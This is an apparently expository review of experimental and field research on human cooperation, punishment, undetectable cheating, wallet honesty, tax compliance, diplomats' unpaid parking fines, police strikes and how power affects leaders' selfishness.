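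Punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of players' money, but on average it lowered their earnings. On a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything, groups scored 0.71 without punishment and 0.63 with it. In a second wave of experiments, on 20 new pairs, the score was 0.72 without punishment and 0.68 with it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

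The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In one cluster of similar games, punishment raised the score from 0.56 to 0.80 (a 43 per cent gain), while in another it cut the score from 0.78 to 0.44 (a 44 per cent loss). Both figures probably overstate the true effects, because they are the extremes of 20 clusters, each with few groups. The second wave is more reliable because 8 to 12 groups played each version. Its effects ranged from a 29 per cent gain to a 44 per cent loss, and Alsobay and colleagues attribute 37 per cent of the variation to real differences between the games.

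The most important difference was whether players could talk. Alsobay and colleagues built a statistical model to predict how well groups would do with punishment, then scrambled one feature of the games at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. Scrambling whether players could chat increased the error by 60 per cent. Scrambling the next most important feature, whether the money started in the common pot or in players' own accounts, increased it by 18 per cent. The damage a fine did relative to its price, which many earlier experimenters had studied, hardly affected the predictions. Longer games made punishment more beneficial only when players could chat. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that people who can talk agree on what they expect of one another and on whom to fine, and then rarely need to fine anyone.

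Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict how groups would do in the new games. The academics' average predictions were barely better than guessing the same figure for every game, and none of the 553 people predicted more accurately than the model.

The 73 per cent that players contributed without punishment is far above what Fehr and Gächter's strangers (19 per cent) and partners (38 per cent) gave. One reason may be that many of the newer groups had other kinds of support. Some could chat, and some could reward one another. In some games the money started in the common pot, so a free rider had to take it out instead of just keeping it. Cooperation therefore does not seem to need punishment in particular. Contributions collapse without it when players are silent, anonymous and have no other way to influence one another.

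### Punishing on behalf of others

Punishers in a public goods game have usually lost money to the people they fine, so they may be seeking revenge. In third-party punishment, the punisher is not the one harmed. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested whether people punish in this situation in experiments published in 2004, which Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien (2007) summarise in *Audience effects on moralistic punishment*. A dictator with 100 points could share them with a recipient, and an onlooker with 50 points could spend them to punish the dictator. Each point spent took three from the dictator.

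Fourteen of the 22 onlookers were willing to pay to punish the dictator. If he gave nothing, they spent 14 points on average, which cost him 42. That left him with 58 points, more than the 50 he would have had after an equal split. Carpenter and Matthews point out in *Norm Enforcement* that selfishness may have been profitable only because there was a single onlooker. Two onlookers who each spent 14 points would have cost him 84.

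Onlookers in other experiments have been less willing to pay to punish. Kurzban and colleagues cite one by Turillo and others in which only 15 per cent of people spent money to punish an unfair player, and the share who punished a fair player was not significantly lower. In a public goods experiment by Carpenter and Matthews, 10 per cent of players fined members of another group, and they spent about ten cents out of average earnings of $16.

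Some onlookers may punish to impress whoever is watching them. To test this, Kurzban and colleagues had students play a trust game and picked out a player who had responded to a partner's trust by taking $39 of the $40 available. They then gave 43 other students $7 each, which they could spend on reducing that player's earnings by $3 for every dollar. Some students sealed their decision in an envelope and dropped it into a bin, so that nobody could know what they had spent. The others had to count out the money in front of an experimenter.

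In private, 9 of 24 students (38 per cent) paid to punish. When the experimenter would know, 9 of 19 did (47 per cent). The main statistical test narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), but students were clearly more likely to spend over half their money when the experimenter would find out. In a second experiment, a prisoner's dilemma, people again punished more when others would learn of it. An audience therefore makes punishment harsher, but more than a third of the students in the first experiment punished in complete secrecy, about the same as the share of dictators who gave something in Hoffman and colleagues' double-blind game.

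*Do humans really punish altruistically?* (Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough, 2013) questions whether even this much third-party punishment is genuine. Fehr and Fischbacher's onlookers had to state in advance what they would do to a dictator who gave nothing, 10 points, and so on. Pedersen and colleagues argue that people in this position overestimate how angry they would be. In their own experiment, participants responded to unfairness as it happened, and victims punished it but witnesses did not. The witnesses also felt more envy of the unfair person's gains than moral anger.

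The secret punishers in Kurzban and colleagues' experiment are harder to explain this way, because they were responding to something a real person had already done. But the researchers gave them $7 and asked how much of it they wanted to spend on deductions. As in the dictator game, participants may have taken the question itself as a hint that they ought to spend something.

### What punishers gain

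If people punish partly to impress observers, observers must think better of them for it. In 2016 Jillian Jordan and colleagues proposed that third-party punishment signals trustworthiness. Punishing unfairness is less of a burden for someone who has good reasons to treat others fairly than for a cheat, so observers can treat it as evidence that the punisher is trustworthy. In their experiments, participants entrusted more money to people who had punished a selfish player, and those people did return more. When players could signal their trustworthiness by helping the victim instead, they punished less, and observers gave less weight to whether they had punished.

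People who gain a good reputation by punishing may not be seeking one. They may act only out of indignation, while the habit of doing so brings them partners who trust them. But punishing others is not a reliable signal of trustworthiness in every setting. In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment, players who were immune from punishment fined others for what they were doing themselves, and the review *Punishment* cites a one-shot public goods game in which free riders punished as much as cooperators.

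Paying punishers in cash can reduce sharing. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) gave each of 950 dictators $20, which they could either keep or split equally with a recipient. Some were told that a third party would receive a bonus for punishing them. About 58 per cent shared with no punisher and 59 per cent with an unpaid one, but only 49 per cent shared when the punisher was paid. Unpaid punishers did not increase sharing in this one-shot game, but they did stop it from declining in a later experiment with repeated rounds.

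In that later experiment, paid punishers fined 72 per cent of selfish decisions, compared with 51 per cent for unpaid punishers. They also fined 23 per cent of fair decisions, compared with 8 per cent. These rates do not explain why dictators became meaner. Suppose every fine is $10. A dictator facing a paid punisher expects to end up with $12.80 if he keeps everything (20 − 0.72 × 10) and $7.70 if he shares (10 − 0.23 × 10), so he gains $5.10 by being selfish. With an unpaid punisher he gains $5.70. A calculating dictator should therefore have been slightly more willing to share when the punisher was paid. Dictators also shared less from their first round with a paid punisher, before they had experienced any fines.

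Alam and Rai think that the payment changes what a fine means. A dictator learns that he has behaved badly when he is fined by someone with nothing to gain, but he may learn nothing when the punisher earns a bonus. In another experiment they programmed the punisher to fine every selfish decision and no fair one, so dictators ended up with $10 whatever they did. Sharing increased over eight rounds with both kinds of punisher, but it remained lower when the punisher was paid. Sharing largely recovered only when the rules allowed punishers to fine selfish dictators and no one else.

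The recipients did not expect paid punishment to leave them worse off. When 399 of them could choose the conditions they would play under, 42.5 per cent asked for a paid punisher, 33 per cent for no punisher and 24.5 per cent for an unpaid one. With a paid punisher who could impose large fines, they could expect $4.73, almost a fifth less than the $5.84 they could expect with no punisher. All the participants were American, and the bonus was the only selfish motive that Alam and Rai tested. Still, the result suggests that rewarding people for punishing can produce more punishment and less cooperation. Rewarding punishers with a good reputation instead of money may avoid the problem, because a good reputation is harder to earn by fining people who have done nothing wrong.

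### Punishment outside the laboratory

Players in these experiments can fine a free rider by pressing a key, without risking physical retaliation. Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity*, therefore distinguishes a narrow and a wide interpretation of the results. On the narrow interpretation, the experiments measure people's willingness to pay to punish free riders. On the wide interpretation, they also reproduce the mechanism that sustains cooperation in everyday life. Guala thinks the experiments may well be useful for measuring motives, but that evidence from outside the laboratory counts against the wide interpretation.

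He finds no evidence that the small egalitarian societies studied by anthropologists enforce cooperation through costly punishment. Historical evidence also suggests that groups usually rely on institutions that coordinate punishment, make it less burdensome, and give people more reason to care about their future dealings. Alam and Rai cite recent research suggesting that third-party punishment was rare before modern states.

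Herbert Gintis and Ernst Fehr, two leading advocates of strong reciprocity, replied that costly punishment may be rare because it works. Fehr and Gächter's partner groups show how this could happen. By the last round with punishment, 82.5 per cent of the players were contributing everything, so there were few free riders left to fine. Yet in the session where Fehr and Gächter then withdrew punishment, contributions fell at once. The rarity of punishment is therefore only weak evidence that people could do without it, though it is no evidence that they depend on it. Guala is right that the wide interpretation needs support from outside the laboratory.

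Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd found that the Turkana, herders in East Africa, punish free riders on a large scale without a state or other central authority. The Turkana raid other groups for cattle in parties that can include several hundred warriors, many of whom barely know one another. Men who desert or hang back may be beaten or fined. The community decides on the penalty and imposes it together, so no single punisher has to sacrifice or risk much. The case shows that cooperation can depend on punishment, but it also fits Guala's view that groups keep the burden of punishing low instead of relying on individuals to make sacrifices.

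To find out whether individuals enforce norms by themselves, Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis had actors drop litter or block the left side of the escalator at the main underground station in Athens, and watched whether anyone objected. The station was so busy that people who objected could hardly expect to meet the offender again. Only a minority did object, and they objected less often to littering than to blocking the escalator, although more people knew the norm against littering. This may be partly because a blocked passenger has a personal reason to complain, while someone who merely sees litter does not.

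In a later experiment at a German railway station, Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Bettina Rockenbach also gave passers-by a chance to help the litterer. Some confronted him and others withheld their help, which is a safer way to punish. People were less likely to confront him when they could withhold help instead. Strangers did not reward those who had confronted a litterer, so people who do this in public may not gain the trust that punishers gained in Jordan and colleagues' laboratory research. In a third study, the same researchers had actors drop more litter. People found this worse, but they were no more likely to punish it, and they were more worried that the offender would retaliate.

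## Enforcement: honesty and public order without penalties

Few passers-by will confront a litterer, and most societies leave more serious punishment to police, courts and tax offices. It is hard to tell how much honesty and order depend on these institutions while they are operating, because honest taxpayers and those who only fear a penalty both file accurate returns. The best evidence comes from people who knew they could not be punished, and from places where the police suddenly disappeared.

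### Cheating that nobody can detect

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013), in *Lies in disguise*, measured cheating with a design that could not identify individual cheats. Students in Zurich rolled a die in private and typed in the result of their first roll. A reported 1 to 5 paid that number of Swiss francs, and a 6 paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and encouraged students to roll again to check that the die was fair, so the number left showing could not reveal whether a student had lied about the first roll.

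A student who claimed 5 francs might really have rolled a 5. In a large group of honest people, however, each payoff should come up about a sixth of the time. The 389 students who played the basic version for the first time made these claims:

| Francs claimed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Expected if all were honest | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

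Hardly anyone would lie to earn nothing, so the students who claimed 0 were presumably honest people who had rolled a 6. Honest people roll a 6 one time in six, so their share of the group is about six times the share who claimed 0, or 39 per cent (6 × 6.43 = 38.6). Claims of 5 exceeded the honest level by 18.3 percentage points. Students who would claim 5 whatever they rolled would actually roll a 5 one time in six, so this excess is five-sixths of their share, which is therefore 22 per cent (18.3 × 6/5). Both shares are upper limits.

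The remaining students seem to have lied without taking all they could. Far more claimed 4 francs than a fair die would produce, so some must have rolled a lower-paying number and claimed a franc less than the maximum. Wanting to look less suspicious to others does not seem to explain this, because claims were just as high on average in a double-blind version. Students in that version took their winnings from an envelope of coins, sealed up the rest and dropped it into a box, so nobody could know what any of them had claimed. The average claim was 3.42 francs, the same as in the comparison group. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that people disguise their lies partly to keep a good opinion of themselves. Modesty may also contribute a little, since 5 of 34 students took less than 5 francs even when they could choose an amount without rolling.

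The average claim would have been 2.50 francs if every student had been honest and 5 francs if every student had claimed the maximum. The actual average was 3.52 francs, so the students took (3.52 − 2.50) ÷ 2.50 = 41 per cent of the possible gain from lying. People usually take less. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 experiments of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, and found that people took about a quarter of what they could have gained. Larger stakes made little difference. Abeler and colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to appear honest, and that neither wish alone explains the results.

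An average of this kind can hide much petty dishonesty. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi cite a field study by Pruckner and Sausgruber of newspapers sold from an unattended box with a coin slot. Just over 30 per cent of customers paid anything, and on average people paid a third of the price.

### Wallets handed in at the counter

In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) tested people who did not know they were in a study. Their assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, hotels, post offices, museums, police stations and similar places in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each time, the assistant told an employee that they had found the wallet in the street, then hurried off without leaving a name. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a shopping list, a key and business cards with a local man's name and email address. Some held no money, and others held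 the local equivalent of $13.45.

Employees emailed the owners of 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with money. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the team also handed in wallets containing $94.15. Across these three countries, the reporting rate was 46 per cent with no money, 61 per cent with $13.45 and 72 per cent with $94.15.

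Only a minority of people expect lost wallets to be reported more often when they contain more money. When Cohn and colleagues asked 299 people to predict the American reporting rates, with a cash bonus for accuracy, their average guesses fell from 73 per cent with no money to 55 per cent with the largest sum. A group of 279 academic economists predicted somewhat more accurately, but also expected the largest sum to lower the rate slightly.

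The explanation that Cohn and colleagues offer has four parts, which a simple inequality can express. Suppose the wallet holds m dollars and other things worth k to the owner. An employee who keeps it gains m and saves the effort c of writing an email. But she may care about the owner's loss, with a weight a on each dollar, and she may feel like a thief, which costs her t(m). She writes to the owner if

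a(m + k) + t(m) > m + c.

Each extra dollar in a wallet adds a full dollar to the gain from keeping it. Few people care as much about a stranger's dollar as about their own, so concern for the owner normally grows by less and cannot by itself make people more honest as the sum grows. For honesty to rise with the sum, the feeling of being a thief must grow too. In surveys in the same three countries, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Leaving out the key made no reliable difference to that feeling, but it lowered the share of wallets reported by 9.2 percentage points. Since the key is useful only to the owner, this suggests that employees also cared about the owner.

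Fear of punishment does not explain why more money led to more honesty. The effect of money did not depend meaningfully on whether there were security cameras, whether other people were present, or how strict a US state's lost-property law was. Employees who reported wallets generally did not keep the cash, since the wallets that the team collected contained more than 98 per cent of the money. Fear may still account for some of the reports, because employees have an employer to worry about and the stranger who handed over the wallet knows who took it.

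The stranger who handed in the wallet may also have set employees an example. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas, points out that this person had apparently just decided not to keep it, whereas the finders in a 1948 study were alone. Scientific American notes that the experiment cannot show what happens to a wallet that a passer-by finds in the street.

### What counts as returning a wallet

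The differences between countries proved more controversial than the effect of money. Average reporting rates ranged from 14 per cent in China to 76 per cent in the highest-ranked country. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) objected that an email is a poor measure of honesty where people prefer to keep a lost wallet safe until the owner comes for it. They repeated the experiment in ten Chinese cities and went back to collect the wallets. According to *Team sets record straight on Chinese citizens' honesty* (Yan, 2023), an article in the state-owned *China Daily*, employees emailed 27.4 per cent of the owners, but the team recovered 77.8 per cent of the wallets. So employees who had not emailed the owner gave back at least half of all the wallets.

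Three of the original researchers, Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn, replied that the employees who did not email were less honest than those who did. In *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"*, they report that money was missing from 13 per cent of the recovered wallets when the employee had not emailed, and from 5 per cent when the employee had. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Even if it is real, 87 per cent of the non-emailing employees whose wallets the team recovered had not taken any money.

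Wallet recovery is also an imperfect measure of unenforced honesty, because an employee who hopes that nobody will come for the wallet can leave it in a drawer and hand it over if somebody does. An employee who emails the owner gives up that chance of keeping it. Emailing is therefore the stricter test, but it wrongly counts as dishonest a careful employee who doesn't usually use email.

Yang and colleagues also argued that Chinese provinces with a more collectivist culture, in which people put more weight on their group than on the individual, returned more wallets, but this part of their case is weak. Their statistical model included a measure of each city's collectivism alongside a separate term for each city, which already contained the same information. As a result, the estimated effect of collectivism depended on which city the researchers chose as the baseline, and could change from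 positive to negative. When Tannenbaum and his colleagues removed the city terms, the effect shrank from 0.456 to 0.097 and was no longer significant.

The means of contact may also matter a great deal. For *Randomized studies in China*, Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025) handed in 660 wallets without money in Shanghai and Beijing. Instead of an email address, each wallet carried a code that opened a page in WeChat, China's most popular messaging app, from which the finder could call the owner. Finders reported 59.3 per cent of the wallets, compared with 7 per cent of the Chinese wallets without money in the original experiment. Hung and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly because the designs differed in several ways, including messages on some wallets that encouraged people to report them.

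They also found a motive that the original researchers had not measured. In an online experiment, Chinese participants were more inclined to suspect a scam when the wallet was empty than when it held a large sum. The owner of an empty wallet might claim that the finder had stolen his money. This suspicion would also make people report fuller wallets more often, even if they did not fear feeling like thieves.

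These disputes cast doubt on the ranking of countries much more than on the main result. Wallets were randomly assigned to contain money or not, so a local habit of ignoring email affects both kinds equally. Even in the replication by Yang and colleagues, employees emailed the owner more often when the wallet contained money.

### A tax without inspectors

Unlike someone who keeps a lost wallet, a tax evader has no particular victim to picture. Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2014), in *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance*, studied a small local tax that members of the Protestant church in part of Bavaria legally owe. Every year the church posts members a form asking them to calculate what they owe, between 5 and 100 euros depending on income, and to transfer it. The church had the right to check the answers against income tax records, which would have exposed every evader,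 but it had never done so. The researchers had access to those records and could see who paid what.

About 20 per cent of members paid at least what they owed. The rest underpaid, and most of them paid nothing. Few had thought the church might check, because telling members outright that it would not check barely changed their payments.

Some of the 20 per cent paid more than they owed, which the church welcomes as a donation. But an unusually large number paid exactly what they owed. People who only wanted to support their parish would have no reason to choose that exact sum, so Dwenger and colleagues take this as evidence of a sense of duty to obey the law.

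They then sent letters to almost 40,000 randomly selected members, and some of the letters announced a real chance of an audit. Members who had underpaid now paid considerably more, especially when told that half of those paying less than a certain amount would be audited and no one paying more would be. Members who had already been paying in full hardly reacted, so the threat did no detectable harm to their sense of duty.

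Dwenger and colleagues describe the 80 per cent as rational and self-interested, which is probably too harsh. A simpler letter also got previous evaders to pay more, and an easier form would not have changed the mind of someone who had deliberately decided to keep his money. Some had evidently put the form aside because it was a nuisance. The tax is also unusual because it supports an organisation that people may leave, and many members may have seen it as a request for a donation.

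Boyer, Dwenger and Rincke (2016) found that reminding church members that their contribution was a tax they legally owed reduced motivation among those who had little to begin with, and had no effect on those who were strongly motivated. In the experiment by Dwenger and colleagues, thanking people publicly led generous members to give more but evaders to pay even less, perhaps because praise for paying suggests that paying is optional.

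### Diplomats and their parking fines

New York police could ticket United Nations diplomats for illegal parking, but until late 2002 immunity protected diplomats who ignored the fines. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) uses the city's records to compare diplomats from 149 countries who worked in the same few streets under the same rules. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, with fines of over $18 million.

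In October 2002 the city gained the power to take away the diplomatic plates of any car with three or more unpaid tickets, and it immediately used this power against 30 countries as a warning to others. Unpaid violations fell by about 98 per cent.

| Country | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 119.0 | 1.64 |
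| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Indonesia | 36.5 | 0.73 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Spain | 12.9 | 0.52 |

The average Kuwaiti diplomat left about one parking ticket unpaid every working day. Diplomats from Canada, Japan and the Scandinavian countries left none, though they were equally immune from penalties. Fisman and Miguel conclude that diplomats brought their countries' norms with them, because those from countries with a reputation for corruption had more unpaid tickets even after allowing for income, region and other differences. However, the simple correlation between corruption and unpaid tickets is only about 0.18, so a country's level of corruption by itself accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation between countries (0.18² ≈ 0.03). Kuwait, which had the worst record, did not rank as especially corrupt.

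The 98 per cent fall could partly reflect diplomats paying their tickets rather than parking legally, because a ticket entered the data only if it was still unpaid after about 100 days. Either way, a modest penalty that the city could impose made nearly all of them obey the law, or at least pay their fines. Before that, only some countries' diplomats had done so.

### When the police disappear

In these cases, officials left one rule unenforced while the rest of the law still applied. Police have sometimes stopped enforcing almost every law at once, and three cases are especially well known.

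Montreal's police and firefighters went on strike for most of a day on 7 October 1969. The psychologist Steven Pinker, then a teenager in the city, reports in *The Blank Slate* (2002) that there were six bank robberies, about a hundred looted shops, twelve fires and some three million dollars in property damage. A crowd led by taxi drivers attacked the garage of a limousine company that had a monopoly on airport trips, somebody shot a provincial police officer dead, and a doctor killed a burglar at the doctor's home.

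Nobody knows how many people took part, but they must have been a small minority. Montreal had about 1.2 million inhabitants, so even 5,000 looters, robbers and rioters would have been fewer than one in 200. The taxi drivers had been in conflict with the limousine company for some time, so they already had a motive, and the strike gave them an opportunity to act on it.

Denmark went without its police for much longer, from September 1944, when German occupation forces arrested them, until the end of the war. Improvised watchmen replaced them as best they could. The criminologist Johannes Andenaes, drawing on an account by Jørgen Trolle, reported that Copenhagen had ten robberies in all of 1939 and about ten a month in 1943, when wartime conditions had already made crime more common. After the arrests, the number soon passed a hundred a month. Thefts reported to insurance companies rose at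 least tenfold.

Fraud and embezzlement, by contrast, did not increase noticeably. Once embezzlement is discovered, the victim usually knows who did it, so catching the embezzler takes little police work, whereas a masked robber relies on not being traced. Wartime shortages and disorder cannot easily explain this difference, because they tempt cashiers as well as robbers. The Danish case is therefore good evidence that the risk of detection had been deterring some people from crime.

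Few of the city's inhabitants committed these robberies. If two men carried out each one and never robbed again, seven months at a hundred robberies a month would have required 1,400 robbers in a city of around 700,000, or one inhabitant in 500. There were far fewer if the same gangs struck repeatedly, as seems likely.

The military police, who patrol the streets in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, stayed in their barracks for about three weeks in February 2017. The law forbids them to strike, so their relatives blocked the gates. Looters emptied shops, buses stopped running, and the federal government sent in soldiers. Newspapers reported that a union of civil police officers had counted about 200 killings. The state normally had a little over three a day, or fewer than 70 in three weeks, so the rate roughly tripled. If a different person committed each of the 130 or so extra killings,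 the killers would have been about one in 30,000 of the state's four million people. Officials blamed many of the deaths on feuds between gangs.

Such cases are famous because they went badly. Erdwin Pfuhl (1983), in *Police Strikes and Conventional Crime*, examined reported crime around police strikes in 11 American cities and found no consistent increase. Supervisors and other forces often keep some patrols going during a strike, and victims may not bother to report a burglary when no officer will come, so his figures could miss a moderate rise. Even so, they make it doubtful that every city would see disorder like Montreal's within hours of losing its police.

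### Conduct after disasters

Floods and earthquakes can also put the police out of action, but the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, a founder of the Disaster Research Center, argued over several decades that looting is rare after natural disasters in countries like the United States. Sociologists who study disasters describe survivors digging out their neighbours, often before any official arrives, and sharing food and shelter. Survivors do not usually panic or turn on one another.

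Rodríguez, Trainor and Quarantelli (2006) found in *Rising to the Challenges of a Catastrophe* that most people behaved helpfully after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. Some residents formed their own rescue parties. Journalists and officials at first spoke of murders and rapes among the people sheltering in the city's stadium, but most of these stories turned out to be false or unconfirmed. There was also looting, both of food and water and of other goods.

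Quarantelli himself identified a clear exception on the Caribbean island of St Croix, where large numbers of people openly looted shops after Hurricane Hugo in 1989 and some police officers joined in. He pointed to the island's sharp inequality, its high rate of theft before the storm and its ineffective police.

Much of the contrast between disasters and police strikes comes from what observers count. Disaster researchers study what most survivors do, while accounts of strikes list the crimes. In Copenhagen, robberies could increase tenfold even if 499 people in 500 never robbed anybody, and a sociologist who interviewed a few hundred residents might well have reported that people were behaving well.

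Unlike a police strike, a disaster also gives everyone the same urgent problem and lets people see their neighbours helping, which encourages conditional cooperators to help too. A strike creates no common task, and because it is announced, would-be robbers know when the police will be away. After an earthquake, they may be busy looking for their own families.

### Do norms outlast enforcement?

A few hours or months without police mostly show how people with existing habits behave, not whether those habits would survive a generation of weak enforcement. Gächter and Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic honesty and the prevalence of rule violations across societies*, studied this question by running the die game with 2,568 students in 23 countries. They rated each country on corruption, tax evasion and political fraud, using data from 2003.

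Students from countries where such violations were common claimed more money on average. They had been children or teenagers in 2003, so their own dishonesty could not have produced that year's ratings. Some other factor, such as poverty or distrust inherited from earlier generations, may still have encouraged both public corruption and private cheating.

Even in the most corrupt countries, the average claim was far below the maximum. Gächter and Schulz compared it with what people would claim if they rolled twice and reported the better roll, instead of the first one as the rules required. Such people never invent a number, which may make the lie easier to excuse. With payoffs from 0 to 5, their average would be

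5 − (1² + 2² + 3² + 4² + 5²) ÷ 36 = 3.47 francs, or whatever the local unit was.

The Zurich students' average of 3.52 is very close to this figure. Living among people who break rules may therefore affect honesty partly by making more excuses acceptable, though people still want an excuse.

Fisman and Miguel tracked diplomats in New York over time and found that the longer diplomats stayed without enforcement, the more parking tickets they left unpaid. The increase was especially large among those from countries with little corruption, who had the most room to become less honest. This is the closest evidence on what happens when people move somewhere without enforcement, and it suggests that their honesty gradually declines. But the diplomats were also learning where parking was difficult and what their colleagues got away with, so the increase may not reflect a weakening conscience.

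Honesty also declined with experience in the die game. Among 111 students who took part twice, the average claim rose from 3.15 francs to 4.04, or from 26 to 61 per cent of the possible gain from lying. Some may have feared a hidden check the first time and found that nothing happened. Even so, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate that at least 35 per cent of the students were honest both times. They base this on the students who claimed 3 francs or less the second time, whose earlier claims were spread almost as evenly as honest rolls would be.

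Enforcement can itself weaken a norm. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about three dollars, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres rose over the following weeks to about twice its earlier level. It hardly changed at the four centres without a fine.

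Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine led parents to see the teacher's extra time as something they could buy rather than a favour. A parent who had felt guilty about keeping her waiting could now pay for her time, and cheaply. They also consider a less moral explanation. Before the fine, parents did not know how the centre would react to repeated lateness and might have feared a serious penalty, such as losing the child's place. Once the fine was set at 10 shekels, they could infer that nothing worse would happen.

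Both explanations depend on the penalty being small. Diplomats in New York stood to lose their plates after three ignored tickets, not just a few dollars, and nearly all of them complied. The threat of an audit did not discourage dutiful church members. So penalties do not always drive out a sense of duty, though a penalty may do so if it is easier to bear than the guilt it replaces.

The centres abolished the fine in the seventeenth week. For the remaining four weeks of the study, parents arrived late as often as they had under the fine. That was too short a time to know whether their earlier consideration for the teachers would eventually have returned.

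## Power: people whom nobody can hold to account

Power, like secrecy, can free people from penalties. The diplomats who parked illegally in New York did not need to hide it, because the city could not make them pay their fines. A powerful person can act openly because his victims can't retaliate and he doesn't need their help. Someone who acts in secret escapes blame only for that act, and only while the secret lasts. He still depends on other people for almost everything else. Gyges used the secrecy his ring gave him to kill the king and take the throne, and after that he hardly needed it.

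Evidence about secrecy therefore does not settle how people behave when they have power, which could make them behave worse than secrecy does, or better. A student who gives money to a stranger in a double-blind experiment may be following a habit he keeps because he needs his friends' goodwill the rest of the week. A ruler may not need anybody's goodwill for years. He can also gain far more than a few dollars by being selfish, and if his subordinates praise whatever he does, he will find it easy to think well of himself. But everybody can see what he does, and he may care how people will remember him.

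### Control over other people's pay

In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis had 28 business students supervise workers on a simulated task. Half of the supervisors could raise or cut a worker's pay or transfer him, while the rest could only try to persuade him. According to *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013), supervisors with these powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in only 16 per cent of them. A pay rise is an ordinary way to motivate someone, so this is not in itself abuse.

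More worryingly, supervisors with powers rated their workers lower and were more likely to think that the workers made an effort only for the pay. Only 5 of the 14 supervisors with powers (35 per cent) wanted to meet their worker for a coffee or a coke, compared with 11 of the 14 other supervisors (79 per cent). Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. In MacLellan's own very small replication, supervisors hardly used their powers.

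Kipnis's supervisors had little to gain by treating anyone badly. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) let leaders profit at their followers' expense. They randomly appointed 162 of 478 students at a Swiss business school as leaders. By default, a leader received 220 points and each follower 190, with 100 points worth $5.60. The leader could give up 10 points to bring everyone to 210, or take more, in which case the followers together lost six points for every five the leader gained. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a fourth option that let them take much more.

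| Followers | Options | Most the leader could gain | What each follower then lost | Estimated share of leaders who took extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 50 | 60 | 39% |
| 3 | 3 | 50 | 20 | 61% |
| 1 | 4 | 150 | 180 | 59% |
| 3 | 4 | 150 | 60 | 78% |

Leaders with the most power took extra twice as often as those with the least. But they also stood to gain more for the same loss to each follower. A leader with one follower and three options could gain 50 points by making her lose 60, while a leader with three followers and four options could gain 150 by making each of them lose 60. Someone who cares how badly any one person fares would be more tempted in the second situation, even if his character stayed the same. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that more followers meant less harm to each, and compare this to a politician who steals from the public purse, where each taxpayer loses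 very little. The fourth option may also have made the milder form of taking look moderate, much as the option to take money reduced giving in List's dictator games.

In a second experiment, 168 leaders each made 15 decisions, in three stages of five. Before appointing them, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader would do. Only 3 per cent approved of taking extra at a follower's expense, and the researchers announced this result to everyone. All leaders began with one follower and three options. The researchers gave 72 of them, chosen at random, two more followers in the second stage and a fourth option in the third stage.

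Most leaders had said beforehand that taking extra was wrong. Among these leaders, 19 per cent of those who gained power never took extra in the last two stages, compared with 47 per cent of those whose power stayed the same. The estimated share of leaders who took extra in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 per cent to 25 and then to 39 among those who gained power, but stayed between 13 and 15 per cent among those who did not. Most of the increase came in the last stage, when the largest possible gain tripled from 50 points to 150. The earlier increase, after leaders acquired more followers, could have been due to chance (p = 0.06).

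The students had filled in a personality questionnaire some weeks earlier, and those who scored high on honesty took less in the first stage. But more power increased their taking about as much as it increased everyone else's. An honest leader who gains power might therefore treat followers worse than before, but still better than a dishonest leader would. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out that honesty modestly reduces the effect of power. Power affected leaders with high testosterone more than twice as much as those with low testosterone. Mead et al. (2018) suggest that power may give people with high testosterone a stronger sense of entitlement.

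### Does power strengthen a conscience?

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment. They found that people who felt powerful acted more selfishly if being moral was a weak part of their identity, and less selfishly if it was a strong part. Feeling powerful also made the first group less alert to moral issues and the second group more alert. MacLellan describes a similar result from a 2001 study by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh, in which students divided work between themselves and an absent participant. Students who usually looked after others' needs took on more of the work, while those who usually kept track of what they were owed left more of it to the other person.

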